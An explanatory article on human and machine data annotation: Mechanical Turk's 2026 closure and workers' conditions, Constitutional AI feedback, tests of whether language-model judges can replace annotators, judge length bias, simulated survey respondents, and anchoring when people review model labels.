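Machine answers can make data on opinions misleading, even though opinion questions have no correct answer. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, by Zhang, Xu and Alvero, compared answers that people wrote before ChatGPT with answers from language models. The models' answers were more alike and more positive, especially about social groups. A requester could easily mistake that uniformity for a consensus.

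### The end of Mechanical Turk

Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers on 30 July 2026. The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* reported at the time that existing customers could keep using the service. Less than a month later, a banner on the site announced that the service would close, and it did on 30 September.

The banner gave no reason except that Amazon had made the decision "following an assessment". AI may have hastened the closure, since machines can now do many of the jobs that the site once offered, and workers' use of chatbots made its data less valuable. But complaints about data quality began years before ChatGPT, and rival companies that also sell human judgements have grown. Krista Pawloski, a worker and an organiser with the workers' group Turkopticon, says that Amazon had been putting less into the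 site for years while workers moved to competitors. Amazon has published nothing that would show whether AI contributed to the decision.

Pawloski began working on Amazon's MTurk in 2008, tagging photographs while on maternity leave. In *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race*, an article in the magazine In These Times, she recalls saying "Hey Google" into a microphone 72 times in a day, and moderation jobs that showed workers beheadings. Requesters could refuse to pay without consequences. She cites a 2016 Pew study in which more than half of the workers earned less than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour.

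Another organiser, Kauffman (2026), writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that she needed work she could do from home because of illness. She says that only a fraction of workers saw the banner, and that most of those she met heard the news from one another. Amazon's email came on 27 August, about a month before the closure. According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026), requesters had until 30 October to judge the remaining work, after which Amazon would approve it automatically. Amazon promised to pay for all approved tasks but announced no compensation for lost work.

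### Feedback from a model with written principles

Developers who openly replace annotators can have a model make the comparisons that train another model. Anthropic described an influential version in *Constitutional AI* (2022), which works roughly like this:

1. A language model writes two answers to a request.
2. A judging model reads both answers together with a written principle, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful one.
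3. The judging model gives a probability to each choice, for example 80% to A and 20% to B.
4. A reward model trains on those probabilities as a soft label. Its loss is lowest when A scores higher than B by log(0.8 ÷ 0.2), or 1.39.

The rest is ordinary RLHF. In the original work, people still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness, while the model judged harmlessness.

People write the principles but don't have to read each pair of answers. This makes comparisons cheap and lets developers change the standard by editing a sentence. But one model labels every pair, so its biases affect the whole dataset. Written principles also miss some of what people value, as the written criteria for stories did.

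### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

A model that matches the majority label 80% of the time may be better or worse than a person, because people don't always match the majority either. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, therefore compare the model with individual annotators. Their test needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items:

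1. Leave out one annotator, say Ana.
2. On each item, check whether Ana or the model agrees more with the remaining annotators. A tie counts for both.
3. Check that the model's total is not much lower than Ana's. The model may fall short by up to 10 percentage points if Ana is a crowd worker and 20 if she is an expert, because experts cost more.
4. Repeat this for every annotator. The model passes if it is good enough against at least half of them.

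Suppose the model is closer to the other annotators on 12 of 100 items, Ana is closer on 18 and they tie on 70. Ties count for both, so the model scores 82% and Ana scores 88%. With so few items, the true gap could plausibly be as large as 15 points. The model would pass if Ana were an expert but fail if she were a crowd worker, because the test allows a larger gap for experts. A pass therefore means that the model is an acceptable trade-off, even if it may be slightly worse than a person.

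Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one model passed with some form of instructions. Results varied even within a dataset. On photographs of skin lesions, the models passed on questions about colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

The test requires the same people to label the whole sample, which rarely happens in crowd work. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) removed this requirement. It takes three human labels for each item, replaces one at random with the model's, and checks whether Krippendorff's alpha falls too far. By default, disagreement, which is 1 minus alpha, may grow by a tenth. If the human labels have an alpha of 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so alpha may fall by at most 0.04.

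Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets, and the models passed in 35% of 201 pairings. The figure rose to 47% when each model used its best-performing instructions, though picking the best of several attempts slightly overstates the models' performance. Results depended most on the task. Every model passed on restaurant reviews, and none passed on judging persuasiveness. On a set of tiny photographs with known answers, eight of the nine set-ups at least as accurate as an average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

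The test is least informative about questions of taste. When people hardly agree with one another, replacing one of them with a model can't reduce their agreement much. In simulations, even random answers sometimes passed when people's alpha was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend an alpha of at least 0.2. Several of their datasets of preferences between generated images, videos or voices scored lower than that.

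Passing the test also supports replacing only one person in a group. Three labels from the same model are not independent judgements, and a model that shares the group's mistakes will pass easily.

### Good averages, unreliable single judgements

A model judge can be useful for ranking chatbots but a poor guide to individual answers. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, June 2026) compared 25 language models and had 151 people and three model judges rate answers on five qualities, including caution and wordiness. Depending on the quality, the correlation between people's and judges' ratings ranged from 0.14 to 0.60 for single answers and from 0.38 to 0.78 for each model's average.

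Only about three people rated each answer, so the ratings of single answers were noisy. Contreras also picked answers with a wide range of scores, which tends to raise the correlations. Still, the difference matters for training, because a reward model learns from individual comparisons, while a leaderboard needs only averages.

The judges also shared a bias. Their scores for wordiness had a correlation of 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for people's scores. Three judges that all rely heavily on length will agree closely with each other, so finding the bias requires comparing their ratings with people's.

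### Simulated respondents

Some researchers use models to stand in for a whole population. *Anamnesis* (Yu, Suh and colleagues, July 2026) presents a free tool that holds 35,000 invented life stories. A user chooses an audience, and the model answers the survey once for each matching story, with its earlier answers in context.

On three Pew Research Center surveys, the life stories brought the spread of answers closer to the real one than short descriptions of traits such as age and race did. For questions about food and medicine, the distance from the real answers was about 0.15 with life stories and at least 0.24 with short descriptions. The figure for real people was 0.06.

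On 49 *New Yorker* caption contests, the simulated crowd picked the real crowd's favourite 59.2% of the time, compared with 51.0% for short descriptions. The difference is only four contests, and the 95% range for the better method is 45% to 72%, so the majority verdicts may be little better than guessing. The share of individual votes for the real favourite rose from 52.0% to 59.8%, which is firmer evidence of some improvement.

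Yu and colleagues say their system is not a substitute for studies with people. They recommend it for testing a questionnaire, which may reveal confusing questions before anyone pays for real answers. A simulated crowd can't reflect a change in taste that is absent from the model's data.

### Checking a machine's suggestion

When people check a model's labels instead of labelling from scratch, the model's suggestions change their judgement, an effect psychologists call *anchoring*. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The typical estimate was 25% after the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% after it stopped at 65. A capable model's label is far more persuasive than a random number, and accepting it takes less work than changing it.

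In a hypothetical example, a model labels 85% of photographs correctly, and an annotator working alone labels 80% correctly. When she is shown the model's labels, she keeps 98% of the correct ones but fixes only 40% of the wrong ones. Her final labels are right 89.3% of the time (0.85 × 0.98 + 0.15 × 0.40), so checking improves accuracy, but most of the remaining errors are ones the model made and she didn't fix.

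Adding more checkers improves accuracy very little. When three people see the same suggestion and vote, they are right about 90% of the time, barely more often than one person. They correct only 35% of mistaken suggestions, because each person is more likely to miss a mistake than to catch it.

These labels would also make a misleading test of the model, because it agrees with them 92% of the time (0.85 × 0.98 + 0.15 × 0.60) but is right only 85% of the time. Measuring the model's accuracy requires some labels from people who have not seen its answers.

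The simplest remedy is to ask for the person's answer first and show the model's afterwards. reCAPTCHA did something similar, since visitors typed the unknown word without seeing the text-recognition programs' output. A requester who can't afford this for every item can do it for a random sample, or plant some wrong suggestions as gold questions. Sending people only the items where the model has low confidence saves more money, but nobody sees the mistakes it makes with high confidence.

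### What people are hired for now

As models take over simple labelling, developers pay people for judgements that models can't yet supply reliably. The Decoder reports that AI companies now tend to rely on suppliers such as Scale AI and Surge AI, which employ vetted experts for difficult cases. Mercor and Prolific also recruit people to train models. The Next Web describes a growing market that has moved from tasks that paid a few cents each to selected workforces and expert annotation.

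Some of this work is still pairwise comparison, but of answers that take special knowledge to judge. A lawyer comparing two draft contracts may notice a missing clause, while somebody without legal training may prefer the one that reads better. Expertise matters more as wrong answers become more convincing.

Experts also write grading criteria for a model to apply. For HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, 262 doctors wrote 48,562 criteria for judging answers in 5,000 conversations about health. A criterion might award points for telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance. The model can use these criteria to score any number of answers without more work from the doctors, but a badly written criterion can affect every score that depends on it.

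Other specialists write hard examples, such as questions that the best current models get wrong. A faulty question can pass this filter as easily as a difficult one, as happened with photographs that every classifier got wrong. A second expert should therefore solve each question without seeing the first expert's answer.

That kind of check is expensive. An expert who charges, say, $90 an hour and takes ten minutes per judgement would provide 120 judgements for $1,800, the amount that once bought three labels for each of 10,000 photographs. With three opinions per item, that covers 40 items. Projects with expensive annotators therefore have a strong reason to collect only one opinion per item, but then there is nobody to catch a slip or an unusual view.

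Working conditions affect the answers too. Kauffman lists mass rejections of finished work and suspensions by faulty algorithms among the problems on Mechanical Turk. If workers can lose their pay or their account over an unexpected answer, they have good reason to give the answer they think the requester wants. Fair appeals, and pay for careful answers even when they are unexpected, would protect both the workers and the data.

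Higher pay gives people time to think, but it doesn't guarantee that they will answer without AI. Sehgal and colleagues found that AI help was more common on submissions that took longer and paid more. Their records come from ordinary research studies, but the pattern may extend to specialist work, which is also long and comparatively well paid. Checking that an expert is qualified to answer a question doesn't show whether they answered it themselves.
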